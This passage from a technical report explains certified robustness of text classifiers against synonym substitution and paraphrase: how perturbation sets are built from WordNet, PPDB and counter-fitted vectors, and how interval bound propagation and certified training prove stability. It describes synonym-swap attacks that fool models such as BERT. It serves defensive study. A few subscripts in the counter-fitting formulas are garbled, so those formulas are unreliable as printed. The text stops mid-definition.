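# Synonym substitution sets and learned paraphrase sets in certified robustness of text classifiers

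## What a robustness certificate for text promises

A text classifier assigns each piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The label often changes when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning. A robustness certificate is a proof, or a statement with a stated level of confidence, that the label stays the same for every text in a specified set of rewordings, called the perturbation set. Researchers can define this set by listing allowed synonyms for each word or through a program trained to generate paraphrases. The certificate does not cover texts outside the set.

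### Classifiers, embeddings and rewordings

A neural network calculates with numbers, so a text classifier first turns each word into a word embedding, a vector with a fixed length. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) started from ready-made vectors of 300 numbers per word, which place words that occur in similar contexts near one another. Later layers combine the vectors into one score per label, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score.

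Two words with the same meaning have different vectors, and the difference can change a classifier's prediction. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, one ordinarily trained model correctly labelled a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found". An attacker can search for such swaps systematically. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, tried this on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. It classified 91% of unaltered film reviews correctly, but only 20.1% after a search program chose synonyms to mislead it.

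The following explanation uses a short film review, "I highly recommend it", as an example. The review and its three variants were made up for this report.

- "I strongly recommend it" swaps one word and keeps the meaning.
- "Do yourself a favour and see this film" rewords the whole sentence and keeps the verdict.
- "I hardly recommend it" also swaps one word, in the same position as the first variant, and reverses the verdict.

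A good classifier of film reviews labels the original and the first two variants positive and the last one negative.

### The formal statement

Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to a text x, y for the correct label, and S(x) for the perturbation set of x, which always includes x itself. A certificate for x then establishes that

f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x).

In actual use, nobody knows the true label y, so the same reasoning shows only that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the set. The prediction is stable, but it may be wrong.

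Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, require the correct label to score at least as high as each other label on every text in S(x). Proving this amounts to finding the text where the correct label's lead is smallest and checking that the lead is not negative.

Checking every allowed rewording of a text is rarely feasible. The film reviews that Jia and colleagues used have a median of 10³¹ possible rewordings under their synonym lists. Running an attack program takes much less computation, but a failed attack proves nothing about the rewordings it did not try. Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on short sentences with up to three keyboard typos, where the largest set held 1,436,026 variants, few enough to check them all. A model they had trained on attack examples kept 74.9% accuracy against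 the attack program but 25.8% under the exhaustive check.

Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that the classifier labels correctly and for which the certificate holds. It is a lower limit on the true robust accuracy, and accuracy under any attack that stays inside the set is an upper limit. For the best model that Jia and colleagues trained on film reviews, the limits were 74.2% and 75.0%, so the true robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point. For a model trained on extra examples with random synonyms, the limits were 0.3% and 35.2%, so the true robust accuracy could be anywhere in that range.

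Certified accuracy also depends on the perturbation set. When Ye and colleagues retrained Jia and colleagues' method and certified it over their own synonym list, it reached 79.74%. The two papers sampled different test reviews, which may explain part of the gap between their results. Even so, a certified accuracy means little without its perturbation set.

Not every paper uses the term this way. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) adopts the formal statement above as its goal and reports 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on questions from Yahoo! Answers, but this is the model's accuracy against one attack program, on 1,000 test questions it had already classified correctly. The model classified only 63.3% of all unaltered test questions correctly, so over the whole test set the attack would leave roughly 57% correct (0.907 × 0.633). That figure is an upper limit on robust accuracy, whereas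 the other certified accuracies in this section are lower limits.

### Soundness

A method is sound if it never issues a certificate when some text in S(x) would fool the classifier. Because S(x) is too large to enumerate, sound methods work with a larger region that contains it and is easier to compute with. If the prediction stays the same throughout that region, it stays the same throughout S(x).

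Suppose the correct label's lead over its nearest rival ranges from 0.4 to 2.1 across all the texts in S(x), so the classifier is robust there. Without knowing those two numbers, a sound method computes an interval that is certain to contain them, perhaps −0.2 to 2.9. Because that interval includes negative leads, the method issues no certificate, even though no text in the set changes the answer. A tighter calculation might give 0.1 to 2.5, which would be enough for a certificate. A sound method cannot make the opposite mistake of certifying a classifier that isn't robust on S(x), because if any text in the set had a negative lead, every valid interval would include it.

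A missing certificate can mean that the classifier is fragile or that the calculation is too loose to prove robustness. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes complete verifiers, which settle every query, from incomplete ones, which may return "unknown". Complete verifiers need a lot of computation on large networks, so in practice much certification for text uses incomplete ones.

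### Certainty and stated confidence

The interval argument gives a deterministic guarantee, while randomized smoothing methods give one that holds with a stated confidence. *Text-CRS* (2023) describes how to take any trained classifier, build a second classifier that answers by a vote of the first one's predictions on many randomly altered copies of the input, and derive a guarantee for the second classifier from the vote shares. The guarantee does not carry over to the original classifier.

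There are too many altered copies to compute the exact vote shares, so researchers estimate them by sampling. Ye and colleagues drew 5,000 copies of each review and accepted a 1% risk of error per review. To allow for sampling error, they require the winning label's estimated lead to exceed the theoretical minimum by an extra amount, about 0.046 for two labels. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes words at random instead of replacing them as Ye and colleagues do, and it bounds the vote shares by sampling in the same way.

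The 1% is the risk that an unlucky sample produces a certificate that should not exist. It is not the share of rewordings that may fool the classifier, because a correct certificate covers every text in S(x), exactly as a deterministic one does. With BERT as the underlying model, Ye and colleagues reported 87.35% certified accuracy on a sample of 1,250 reviews, and at that risk level one would expect at most about a dozen false certificates among them.

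Some recent bounds require a further assumption. *CluCERT* (2025), a smoothing method for large language models used as classifiers, approximates one factor in its bound by assuming that whether a random selection of words includes an altered one is roughly independent of the model's answer on the original text. Drawing a larger sample does not make this assumption more likely to hold.

### Two ways for the set to be wrong

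All of this takes S(x) as given. Certificates are useful because people care about rewordings that preserve meaning, and S(x) only approximates the set of those rewordings.

The set can leave out real rewordings. If S(x) contains "I strongly recommend it" but not "Do yourself a favour and see this film", a certificate for the review is valid but gives no protection against the second sentence. Huang and colleagues explicitly place attacks that restructure a sentence, or translate it into another language and back, outside their specification. The set can also leave out word swaps. Bouri and colleagues point out that many certified defences assume access to the attacker's synonym list, which they say is often unrealistic.

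Casadio and colleagues show why the omission can matter. Proposed laws would require a chatbot to disclose that it is not human when a user asks. Users can ask in countless ways, such as "Are you a Robot?" or "Am i texting to a real human?", so a guarantee that covers only a few of them gives little legal assurance. Casadio and colleagues also describe a subtler form of the problem, the embedding gap. Many verifiers check a region of vectors, but usually only a tiny fraction of those vectors correspond to any sentence. A proof can therefore cover infinitely many vectors but hardly any text that a person would write.

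The set can also contain texts whose correct label differs from that of x. Let O(x) be the label that a competent human reader would give. If S(x) contains a text x′ with O(x′) ≠ O(x), and the classifier has a certificate for x with the correct label, then f(x′) = O(x) ≠ O(x′), so the classifier is provably wrong on x′. In the running example, a certificate over a set that includes "I hardly recommend it" guarantees that the classifier labels this lukewarm dismissal positive. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), a paper on image classifiers, divides a perturbation set into members that keep the human label and members that change it. This division depends only on the input and the set, so the fault exists whichever model is trained.

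A change of meaning doesn't always change the label. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) gives the example of a sentence that urges people to go out because the weather is great. Replacing "great" with "bad" changes the meaning, but the sentence still supports the conclusion that there should be outdoor activities. Whether the label changes also depends on the task. For a classifier that sorts texts by topic, "I hardly recommend it" is still a film review.

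In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested a handwritten-digit classifier that other researchers had proved 87% accurate under any change of up to 0.4 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They produced 100 altered digits within that limit by program and 50 by hand, trying each time to turn one digit into another, and 40 people labelled the results. The classifier agreed with the people on 63% of the automatic batch and 12% of the handmade one. The proof was correct. The 12% is not a rate for ordinary inputs, because the editor chose the changes to defeat the classifier, but the proof was meant to cover such deliberate changes.

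When a simple distance defines the set, reducing one of the two faults worsens the other. *AdaptDel* (2025) certifies over all texts within a given number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. With a limit of one word-level edit, the set for "I highly recommend it" contains both "I strongly recommend it" and "I hardly recommend it". The full rewording shares no word with the original and is eight edits away. A limit of eight would include it, along with every other text of up to eight words, such as "This film is a waste of two hours".

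Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that avoids this problem is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Call a distance aligned if every text with the same label as x is nearer to x than any text with a different label. With an aligned distance, one could take one labelled example per class, give each new text the label of the nearest example, and never make an error. Small, careful sets can still exclude all label-changing texts, but they omit some rewordings.

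The second fault affects more than a few test cases, because certified training pushes a model to give one answer across the whole set. Chen and colleagues looked for side effects in language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with SAFER, which feeds the model copies of each example with randomly substituted near-synonyms. The success rate of synonym attacks fell from 31% to 10%. But when an attacker replaced a word with its opposite, the model kept its old answer in 67% of cases, up from 56%. BERT showed a smaller rise, to 63%.

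In a related task, one ordinarily trained BERT model was 97.6% confident that a question about the "sameness" of analog and digital systems duplicated a question about their difference, so the weakness exists before any robust training. The measurements are somewhat imprecise, because replacing a word with its opposite does not always change the correct label. At least one defence, a form of adversarial training without certificates called A2T, changed the antonym figures by no more than a point.

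### Two kinds of set, four questions

Synonym lists and paraphrase generators are two ways of trying to capture the sentences that belong in S(x). A substitution set starts with a list for each word, containing the word itself and its allowed replacements. The set includes every sentence made by choosing one word from each list, sometimes with a limit on how many words change. For "I highly recommend it", the set can include "I strongly recommend it" but not "Do yourself a favour and see this film", because every sentence in the set has four words. It can include "I hardly recommend it" only if "hardly" is on the list for "highly", which anyone can check.

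A paraphrase set contains the sentences that a trained generator produces from the original sentence within a stated limit. All three variants could be members, but there is no list to check them against.

The choice between synonym substitution sets and learned paraphrase sets depends on four questions. How much computation does a proof over the whole set take, and what kind of guarantee does it give? What share of a sentence's real rewordings does the set contain? How many of its members change the sentence's meaning or, worse, its label? Can a person inspect the set and remove bad members?

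## How synonym substitution sets are built

A substitution set needs a list of allowed replacements for every word the classifier may receive as input. Jia and colleagues worked with a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Researchers generate the lists by rule from existing dictionaries, paraphrase databases and word vectors instead of writing them from scratch. Every rule leaves some choices to the researchers, and those choices determine which sentences a certificate covers.

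### Dictionaries and paraphrase databases

WordNet, a lexical database from Princeton University, groups English words that share a sense, so a word with several senses appears in several groups. Miller (1995) counted more than 166,000 pairs of a word and a sense in the database.

Anyone who takes synonyms from WordNet has to decide how to handle words with several senses. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, illustrate the problem with the review "I highly recommend it". In the sense "express a good opinion of", "recommend" shares a group with "commend". In the sense "push for something", it shares a group with "urge" and "advocate". A program that identified the sense used in the review would offer only "commend". The WordNet-based attacks that Chiang and Lee examined merge the groups instead, so the list for "recommend" becomes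 {recommend, commend, urge, advocate} and the substitution set includes "I highly urge it".

The Paraphrase Database (PPDB) uses translated text to pair English expressions that correspond to the same foreign phrase, since such expressions often mean the same thing. Ganitkevitch, Van Durme and Callison-Burch (2013), in *PPDB*, released more than 220 million pairs, including 8 million pairs of single words. The source was over 100 million sentences of bilingual text, according to the abstract of a talk by Ganitkevitch (Natlang, 2013). The builders scored the pairs by how similarly the two expressions behave in a much larger body of ordinary text. *PPDB 2.0* (Pavlick, Rastogi and colleagues, 2015) re-ranked the pairs to agree better with human judgments and labelled each one with a predicted relation, such as equivalence or exclusion.

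Huang and colleagues built their synonym sets from PPDB pairs and filtered them by part of speech, using tags from the software library spaCy. The filter helps keep sentences grammatical because it can stop a noun from replacing a verb, but it does little to prevent unidiomatic substitutions. One of their test sentences says that a film "fails loudly in execution", and the filter allows "fails aloud" because "loudly" and "aloud" are both adverbs. That swap changed the classifier's prediction from negative to positive.

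### Counter-fitted word vectors

Word vectors are a third source. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors, so a program can take a word's nearest neighbours as its synonyms. But opposites also occur in similar contexts. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) examined GloVe, a widely used collection of ready-made vectors. They found "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the five nearest neighbours of "expensive", and the nearest neighbour of "east" was "west".

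Counter-fitting is their repair. It takes finished vectors and shifts them so that listed synonyms move together and listed antonyms move apart. The distance between two vectors is d = 1 − cos, where cos is the cosine of the angle between them. This distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. If v stands for a word's original vector and v′ for its adjusted one, the procedure minimises the sum of three terms, which Mrkšić and colleagues weighted equally:

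- Antonym repulsion: the sum of max(0, 1 − d(v′ᵤ, v′ᵥᵥ)) over all listed antonym pairs (u, w). An antonym pair at distance 0.3 costs 0.7, and a pair at distance 1 or more costs nothing.
- Synonym attraction: the sum of max(0, d(v′ᵤ, v′ᵥᵥ) − 0) over all listed synonym pairs. A synonym pair at distance 0.25 costs 0.25, so the cost disappears only when the two vectors point in the same direction.
- Preservation of the original space: the sum of max(0, d(v′ᵢ, v′ⱼ) − d(vᵢ, vⱼ)) over each word i and every word j that lay within 0.2 of it at the start. Two old neighbours that drift from 0.1 to 0.25 cost 0.15. Moving closer is free.

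The third term extends the effect beyond the listed pairs. It adds a penalty when a word moves away from its original neighbours, so the neighbours tend to move with it. Mrkšić and colleagues looked at 17 word pairs whose similarity was badly wrong in one set of vectors. Counter-fitting corrected eight of them, including five that appeared in neither list. Others, such as "dinner" with "breakfast" and "groom" with "bride", were still too similar afterwards.

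The lists contained 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs, for a vocabulary of the 76,427 most frequent words in film and television subtitles. All the synonym pairs came from PPDB 2.0, where Mrkšić and colleagues treated pairs labelled "equivalence" as synonyms. The antonym pairs came from PPDB's "exclusion" label and from WordNet, and two words counted as antonyms if any of their senses were opposed.

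WordNet's antonyms contributed most to the improvement. Mrkšić and colleagues tested the vectors on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people had ranked by similarity of meaning. The rank correlation with the human ordering was 0.41 for unaltered GloVe vectors, 0.46 after counter-fitting with PPDB synonyms alone, 0.52 with WordNet antonyms alone, and 0.58 with all the constraints combined. For Paragram vectors, already trained on PPDB, only the WordNet antonyms helped, raising the score from 0.69 to 0.74.

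Even after the adjustment, a word's neighbours need not be synonyms. The five nearest neighbours of "expensive" become "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford", which are mostly right, but those of "British" include "London" and "BBC". A related weakness is that counter-fitting moves the two words of a pair without regard to where they end up relative to other words, so a synonym can land close to its partner and also close to words that mean something else. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) introduced a successor method, *Attract-Repel*, that addresses this weakness.

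### Where the neighbour list stops

A nearest-neighbour rule needs a cut-off, or every word would be a synonym of every other. Later certification work inherited the cut-off that Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) chose for an attack program in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. The program takes a word's eight nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted GloVe vectors and drops any more than 0.5 away in Euclidean (straight-line) distance. Jia and colleagues also used eight neighbours within a Euclidean limit.

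In SAFER, by Ye and colleagues, a word's synonym set contains every word whose vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its own, with no maximum number. Similarity is measured after counter-fitting and a further clean-up step called "all-but-the-top". For vectors of length one, a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 0.63, so other things being equal, the SAFER threshold is looser than a Euclidean limit of 0.5.

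A cosine threshold is symmetric, so if "film" passes it for "movie", then "movie" passes it for "film". Ye and colleagues assume this symmetry in their setup. A top-eight rule may not be symmetric, because a word in a crowded part of the space can be among the eight nearest neighbours of a more isolated word that is not among the first word's own eight nearest neighbours.

| Recipe | Vectors | Closeness limit | Maximum neighbours | Language-model filter | Words that may change |
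|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | counter-fitted GloVe | Euclidean distance 0.5 | 8 | keeps the best 4, scored in the altered sentence | 20% of a review |
| Jia and colleagues | counter-fitted | Euclidean limit | 8 | at test time only, scored in the original sentence | all |
| Ye and colleagues | counter-fitted GloVe with further clean-up | cosine of at least 0.8 | none | none | all |
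| *TextAttack* | counter-fitted Paragram | 0.5, apparently on a squared distance | 8 | keeps the best 4, scored in the altered sentence | 20% of a text |

The last row is a reimplementation from *TextAttack* (2020), which presents a software library of attack programs, including one named after Alzantot and colleagues' algorithm. This version starts from Paragram vectors instead of GloVe, possibly because the best-scoring vectors that Mrkšić released with the counter-fitting code also start from Paragram. The library's limit has the same value, 0.5, but the setting is called "max_mse_dist", which suggests a squared distance. Two sets built by "the Alzantot rule" can therefore contain different words.

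Jia and colleagues chose the Alzantot substitutions partly because people had judged them to preserve the label. In the Alzantot study, 20 volunteers read 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. But the attack in that study could change at most 20% of the words in a review. Jia and colleagues let every replaceable word change at once, and the volunteers never saw a review altered that much.

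### Fixing the set to the original sentence

Alzantot and colleagues wrote a search procedure and did not need to specify which sentences it could reach. At each step, the program picks a word in the current sentence, looks up its neighbours, scores them in the current context and swaps in the most damaging one. It then repeats the process on the new sentence.

Suppose "commend" is on the list for "recommend", and "praise" is on the list for "commend" but not for "recommend". The program can still turn "I highly recommend it" into "I highly praise it" in two steps. Whether it may take the first step can also depend on what it has already done to "highly", because the language model scores the candidate next to whatever word now stands there. One list per position therefore cannot describe the set of reachable sentences, and checking whether a sentence belongs to the set requires finding a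 sequence of legal swaps that leads to it. A proof that covers every reachable sentence first needs a description of the set, and the bounds that Jia and colleagues compute start from a fixed list at each position.

With fixed lists, the allowed replacements at position i depend only on the original sentence, and no word may change twice. This gives a substitution set as defined earlier, with one list for each position. It also saves computation, since the program scores the candidates once instead of after every swap, and it prevents the drift in meaning that repeated swaps allow.

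Jia and colleagues found how far such drift could go when they tested whether a classifier could be made robust simply by treating neighbouring words as identical. They put any two words connected by a chain of neighbours in the same class and gave each class a single vector, so that swapping words within a class would not change the classifier's input. Of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, 19,122 fell into one class. It contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", so a film-review classifier built this way would be robust but nearly useless.

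Chains of neighbours can connect antonyms even after counter-fitting, which is meant to separate them, because counter-fitting acts on pairs of words and no single link in a chain has to join two opposites. Each link can join acceptable near-synonyms, and a few thousand such links connect most words of praise and blame. Ye and colleagues also use chained neighbours, but only to choose the random words for their voting procedure. The set their certificate covers contains only direct neighbours.

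The same test found that 24,389 of the 30,878 words outside the large class (79%) had no neighbours. These words make up almost half the vocabulary, although they may be a much smaller share of running text. The synonym set for each one contains only the word itself, so a certificate that allows "every word" to change keeps these words fixed in practice.

Certified training can favour classifiers that rely on words that cannot change, because these classifiers are easy to certify however they treat other words. Jia and colleagues noticed this for words outside the counter-fitted vocabulary. They called reliance on such words a valid way to reach high certified accuracy but not a valid robustness strategy in general, and they deleted those words from every review. They kept the 24,389 words without neighbours, which cannot change either.

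### The language-model filter

A word's neighbour list is the same in every sentence, so some replacements make no sense in context. To remove these, Alzantot and colleagues used a language model, a program that estimates how probable a sequence of words is. For each chosen word, the model ranks the eight candidates by how well they fit the surrounding words, and the attack keeps the best four. The model was slow, so they gave it only one word of context on each side.

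Jia and colleagues replaced it with a faster model that reads six words on each side, and they replaced the ranking with a threshold. A neighbour w of the word xᵢ stays on the list if

log P(window with w) ≥ log P(original window) − 5,

where the window is the word and its context and P is the probability under the language model. If the logarithm is the natural one, the threshold is generous, since a replacement survives unless it makes the window about 148 times less probable (e⁵ ≈ 148). A ranking always discards half of eight candidates, even when all of them fit. A threshold can keep all eight or none.

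The filter checks each replacement with the surrounding words unchanged, but the set contains every combination of the replacements that passed. In one of the altered reviews that Jia and colleagues print, "Jim Carrey shines in this beautiful movie" has become "Jim Carrey stars in this handsome movie". The language model scored "stars" with "beautiful" and "handsome" with "shines", but never the two replacements together. Scoring combinations would bring back the original difficulty, because the words allowed at one position would again depend on the choices at another.

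The filter applies only at test time. During training, the classifier must withstand all the neighbours, including those the language model would reject. Jia and colleagues did this so that the classifier would not specialise in the substitutions that one language model accepts. Their certified accuracies therefore refer to a smaller set than the one they trained on. Ye and colleagues' lists have no context filter, so a synonym of "recommend" with the wrong sense for the review stays on the list if its vector is close enough.

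### How large the sets are

If position i in a text of L words has nᵢ alternatives besides the original word, the full substitution set has (1 + n₁)(1 + n₂)…(1 + n_L) members. Limiting the number of swaps makes the set much smaller. A sentence of ten words with four alternatives each has 40 variants with one swap, 760 with at most two and 8,440 with at most three. Without a limit, the set has 5¹⁰ members, or 9,765,625.

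Huang and colleagues used relatively small sets of variants. Their sentences come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of short extracts from film reviews, and their limit on swaps varied from one to six. The largest set for any test sentence had 49 variants with one swap, 674 with up to two and 5,136 with up to three. Running the classifier on 5,136 sentences is feasible, so they could compare their certificates with an exhaustive check. At six swaps the check was no longer feasible.

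Jia and colleagues use reviews from the film website IMDB that run to hundreds of words, and they don't limit the number of swaps. The median review has 10³¹ variants, and the largest set has 10²⁷¹. Each word with eight alternatives multiplies the number of variants by nine, so 33 such words are enough for 10³¹ variants and about 284 for 10²⁷¹. Alzantot and colleagues give the average length of an IMDB review as 229 words.

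A large set can still lack variety. If each replaceable word has nine options, two members picked at random from a set of 10³¹ differ at about 29 positions, but both words at each position come from the same short list, and the sentence structure never changes. Set sizes also don't show whether PPDB lists are better than neighbour lists, because text length and the swap limit account for much of the difference in size.

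### What people specify and what models supply

Synonym substitution sets are hand-specified to varying degrees, though researchers often contrast them with learned sets. People wrote WordNet's groups. For PPDB, people wrote the translations and a program found the pairs. Counter-fitted vectors are first trained on web text, and a second optimisation then adjusts them to fit pairs that are partly human-made and partly extracted. The language-model filter is also a trained neural network. In the recipe of Jia and colleagues, people directly chose only the number of neighbours (eight), the distance limit, the window (six words) and the tolerance (5).

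Some attack programs use no lexical resource. Chiang and Lee describe two ways of getting candidates from a masked language model such as BERT, which predicts missing words from their context. One hides a word and takes the model's most probable predictions for the gap. The other gives the model the whole sentence and takes its most probable predictions at the word's position. The candidates come entirely from training, but both methods produce a list for each position, and a fixed copy of those lists would define a substitution set like any other.

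All these recipes produce a finite list of allowed words at each position, which someone can print before the classifier runs. Without a filter, a single dictionary describes the sets for all texts, so the entry for "recommend" is the same in every review. With a language-model filter, the entry can differ from sentence to sentence, and a reader has to run the language model on a sentence to check its entries.

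## How certificates cover every combination of synonyms

A review with 10³¹ variants can have synonym sets that total as few as 297 words (33 positions with nine options each). A certification method can work from the 297 words because the choice at one position never rules out a choice at another. The method can look for the worst case at each position separately and then combine the results. The amount of computation grows with the sum of the set sizes, whereas the number of variants grows with their product.

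### A classifier small enough to check by hand

Suppose a classifier for two-word reviews represents each word by two numbers. A word's score is the first number minus the second, and the classifier labels a review positive if its two words' scores add up to more than zero.

| Position | Word | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | (1.0, 0.2) | 0.8 |
| 1 | nice | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.4 |
| 1 | decent | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.4 |
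| 2 | film | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 |
| 2 | movie | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.4 |

The review "good film" scores 0.9. It has six variants, and the lowest total among them is 0.5, for "nice film" and "decent film". Each total is a sum of word scores, so the minimum can be found without scoring all six variants, by adding the lowest score at position 1 (0.4) to the lowest score at position 2 (0.1). A review with 33 positions would need 297 word scores and 33 minima.

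Neural networks are harder to certify because their later layers combine words. A network that has learned that "hardly" reverses the next word might give "hardly good" a lower score than "hardly decent", although "good" is the more positive word on its own. The worst replacement at one position then depends on the words chosen at the other positions, so an exact search could have to check every combination.

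### Boxes and intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) avoids that search by giving up some precision. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every number inside the network, valid for all variants at once, using each layer's limits to calculate the next layer's. Jia et al. and Huang et al. each brought the technique from image classification to text in 2019.

The calculation starts with the word vectors. Write Sᵢ for the synonym set at position i and φ(w)ⱼ for the j-th number in the vector of word w. The limits for that number are

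ℓᵢⱼ = the minimum of φ(w)ⱼ over all w in Sᵢ, and uᵢⱼ = the maximum of φ(w)ⱼ over all w in Sᵢ.

Geometrically, this is the smallest box with sides parallel to the axes that contains every vector in the set. In the example, the first number at position 1 lies between 0.5 and 1.0 and the second between 0.1 and 0.4. At position 2, the ranges are 0.1 to 0.2 and −0.2 to 0. The score in these boxes is lowest when the first numbers are smallest and the second numbers are largest, which gives (0.5 − 0.4) + (0.1 − 0) = 0.2. This is above zero, so the classifier has a certificate for "good film".

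The bound of 0.2 is well below the true minimum of 0.5 because it uses a corner of the first box, (0.5, 0.4), that isn't the vector of any word in the set. That corner pairs the first number of "decent" with the second number of "nice". The worst corner of the second box, (0.1, 0), is the vector of "film", so the second box doesn't loosen the bound.

Adding "passable", with the vector (0.2, 0), to the synonym set of "good" lowers the true minimum to 0.3, because "passable" scores 0.2. Every variant is still positive, so the classifier is still robust. But the first box now stretches from 0.2 to 1.0 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 0.4 in the second. Its worst corner scores −0.2, which lowers the bound for the review to −0.1, so the review can no longer be certified.

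Scoring each word before taking the minimum and maximum fixes this. The scores then range from 0.2 to 0.8 at position 1 and from 0.1 to 0.4 at position 2, so the lower bound is 0.3, which is exact. The order matters because a box around scores cannot mix the numbers of two synonyms. Jia and colleagues note that the box has to come before the network combines information from several words, but can come after any step that processes each word alone.

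From the input boxes onwards, the calculation needs one rule for each kind of operation in the network.

- **Affine layers** multiply their inputs by fixed weights and add a constant: z = a₁x₁ + … + aₘxₘ + b. The largest z takes the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative one. An equivalent form uses midpoints cⱼ = (ℓⱼ + uⱼ)/2 and half-widths hⱼ = (uⱼ − ℓⱼ)/2. The midpoint of z is a₁c₁ + … + aₘcₘ + b, and its half-width is |a₁|h₁ + … + |aₘ|hₘ. For "good film" without "passable", that gives 0.75 ± 0.55, or 0.2 to 1.3. The true range is 0.5 to 1.2.
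- **Increasing functions** keep the order of their inputs, so the limits of the output are the function's values at the limits of the input. This covers the usual activation functions, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero.
- **Products** of two varying numbers reach their extremes at one of four combinations of limits. If x lies between −1 and 2 and y between 3 and 4, the candidates are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so xy lies between −4 and 8. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a text word by word, need this rule because they multiply their signals by variable "gates". Attention layers need it because they compare words by multiplying their vectors together.
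- **Softmax** turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and attention layers use these shares to weight words. The share of item c is largest when its own score is at the upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits, which gives exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + the sum of exp(ℓⱼ) over the other items j). Exchanging upper and lower limits gives the smallest share.

Jia and colleagues derived the product and softmax rules, which made LSTMs and attention models certifiable. The prediction is safe if the lower limit for the correct label's score is above the upper limit for every other label's score. After the first layer, computing these limits takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

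The rules are sound, but each one treats its inputs as if they could vary independently, even when they can't. For example, when a softmax takes two scores between 0 and 1, the rule gives each share an upper bound of 0.73. The next layer then has to allow for shares that add up to 1.46, although real shares always add up to 1. This slack accumulates from layer to layer, and for an ordinarily trained network the final intervals are usually too wide to prove anything. Jia and colleagues could certify only 0.1% of film reviews for their ordinarily trained convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters along the text.

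### Training the network to be provable

Both 2019 papers therefore put the bound into the training objective. Let L be the usual loss, which measures how wrong the network is on the original text, and let U be the upper limit of that loss over the whole substitution set. Jia and colleagues minimise

(1 − κ)·L + κ·U,

with κ set to 0.8 for film reviews. Huang and colleagues obtain U by giving the correct label its lowest possible score and every other label its highest, and then computing the usual loss from those scores. They raise the weight on U gradually from 0 to 0.75. Gradient descent can minimise the combined objective directly, because the limits come from ordinary arithmetic on the network's weights. The network learns to classify correctly and, at the same time, to keep its intervals narrow.

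Training works better if it starts with small boxes. Jia and colleagues first shrink each box towards the original word's vector, then let it grow to full size. When they used full-size boxes from the start, the share of development reviews they could certify fell from 72.5% to 67.6% for the CNN, and from 68.8% to 46.6% for a simpler model that averages word vectors.

The order of operations from the worked example matters even more. Jia and colleagues pass each pretrained word vector through a small trainable layer (a linear transformation followed by ReLU) and then box the result, so certified training can rearrange the vocabulary to fit synonyms into tight boxes. Without the layer, or with the box placed before it, they certified at most 52.2% of the development reviews with a CNN. After certified training, the box was narrower after the layer than before it, relative to the spread of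 the vocabulary, for 78.2% of the words that have neighbours, compared with 54.5% after ordinary training.

The table shows their results on 1,000 IMDB film reviews. Robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack.

| Model | Ordinary training: attack | Ordinary training: certified | Certified training: attack | Certified training: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
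| Average of word vectors | 9.6% | 0.8% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| CNN | 7.9% | 0.1% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| LSTM | 6.9% | 0.0% | 64.7% | 63.0% |

Certified training thus leaves only a small gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. The LSTM does worst, and Jia and colleagues suggest that its long chain of calculations makes the bounds looser. A long chain does not always prevent certification, though. They also trained an LSTM to report whether the first and last words of a short sequence were the same, and it reached 100% certified accuracy even when an attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary.

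The certified CNN was less accurate on unaltered text than the ordinary one, at 81% compared with 89%. It got only 86% of its training reviews right, so it was underfitting, and making it deeper or wider did not help. The drop was smaller in language inference, from 83% to 79%, where short sentences leave fewer words to replace. The simplest model there had a certified accuracy of 72.7%.

Certifying 1,000 reviews with the CNN took 5 seconds, while the attack on the same reviews ran for over three hours without proving robustness. Certified training was slower than ordinary training, with each pass through the data taking two to four times as long. The attack often fooled the ordinary CNN by changing many words, up to 15 in one of the printed examples, but it either fooled the certified CNN by changing a couple of words or failed.

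### When only a few words may change

The box calculation lets every word change at once. If the substitution set allows at most δ changes, the box is still sound, but it contains sentences the set excludes. Huang and colleagues replaced the box with a simplex, a region spanned by a short list of corner points.

Write x₀ for the original sentence, as one long vector made of all its word vectors, and p₁, …, p_M for the M sentences that differ from it by one synonym. The corners of the region are x₀ itself and the M points

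x₀ + δ·(pₘ − x₀).

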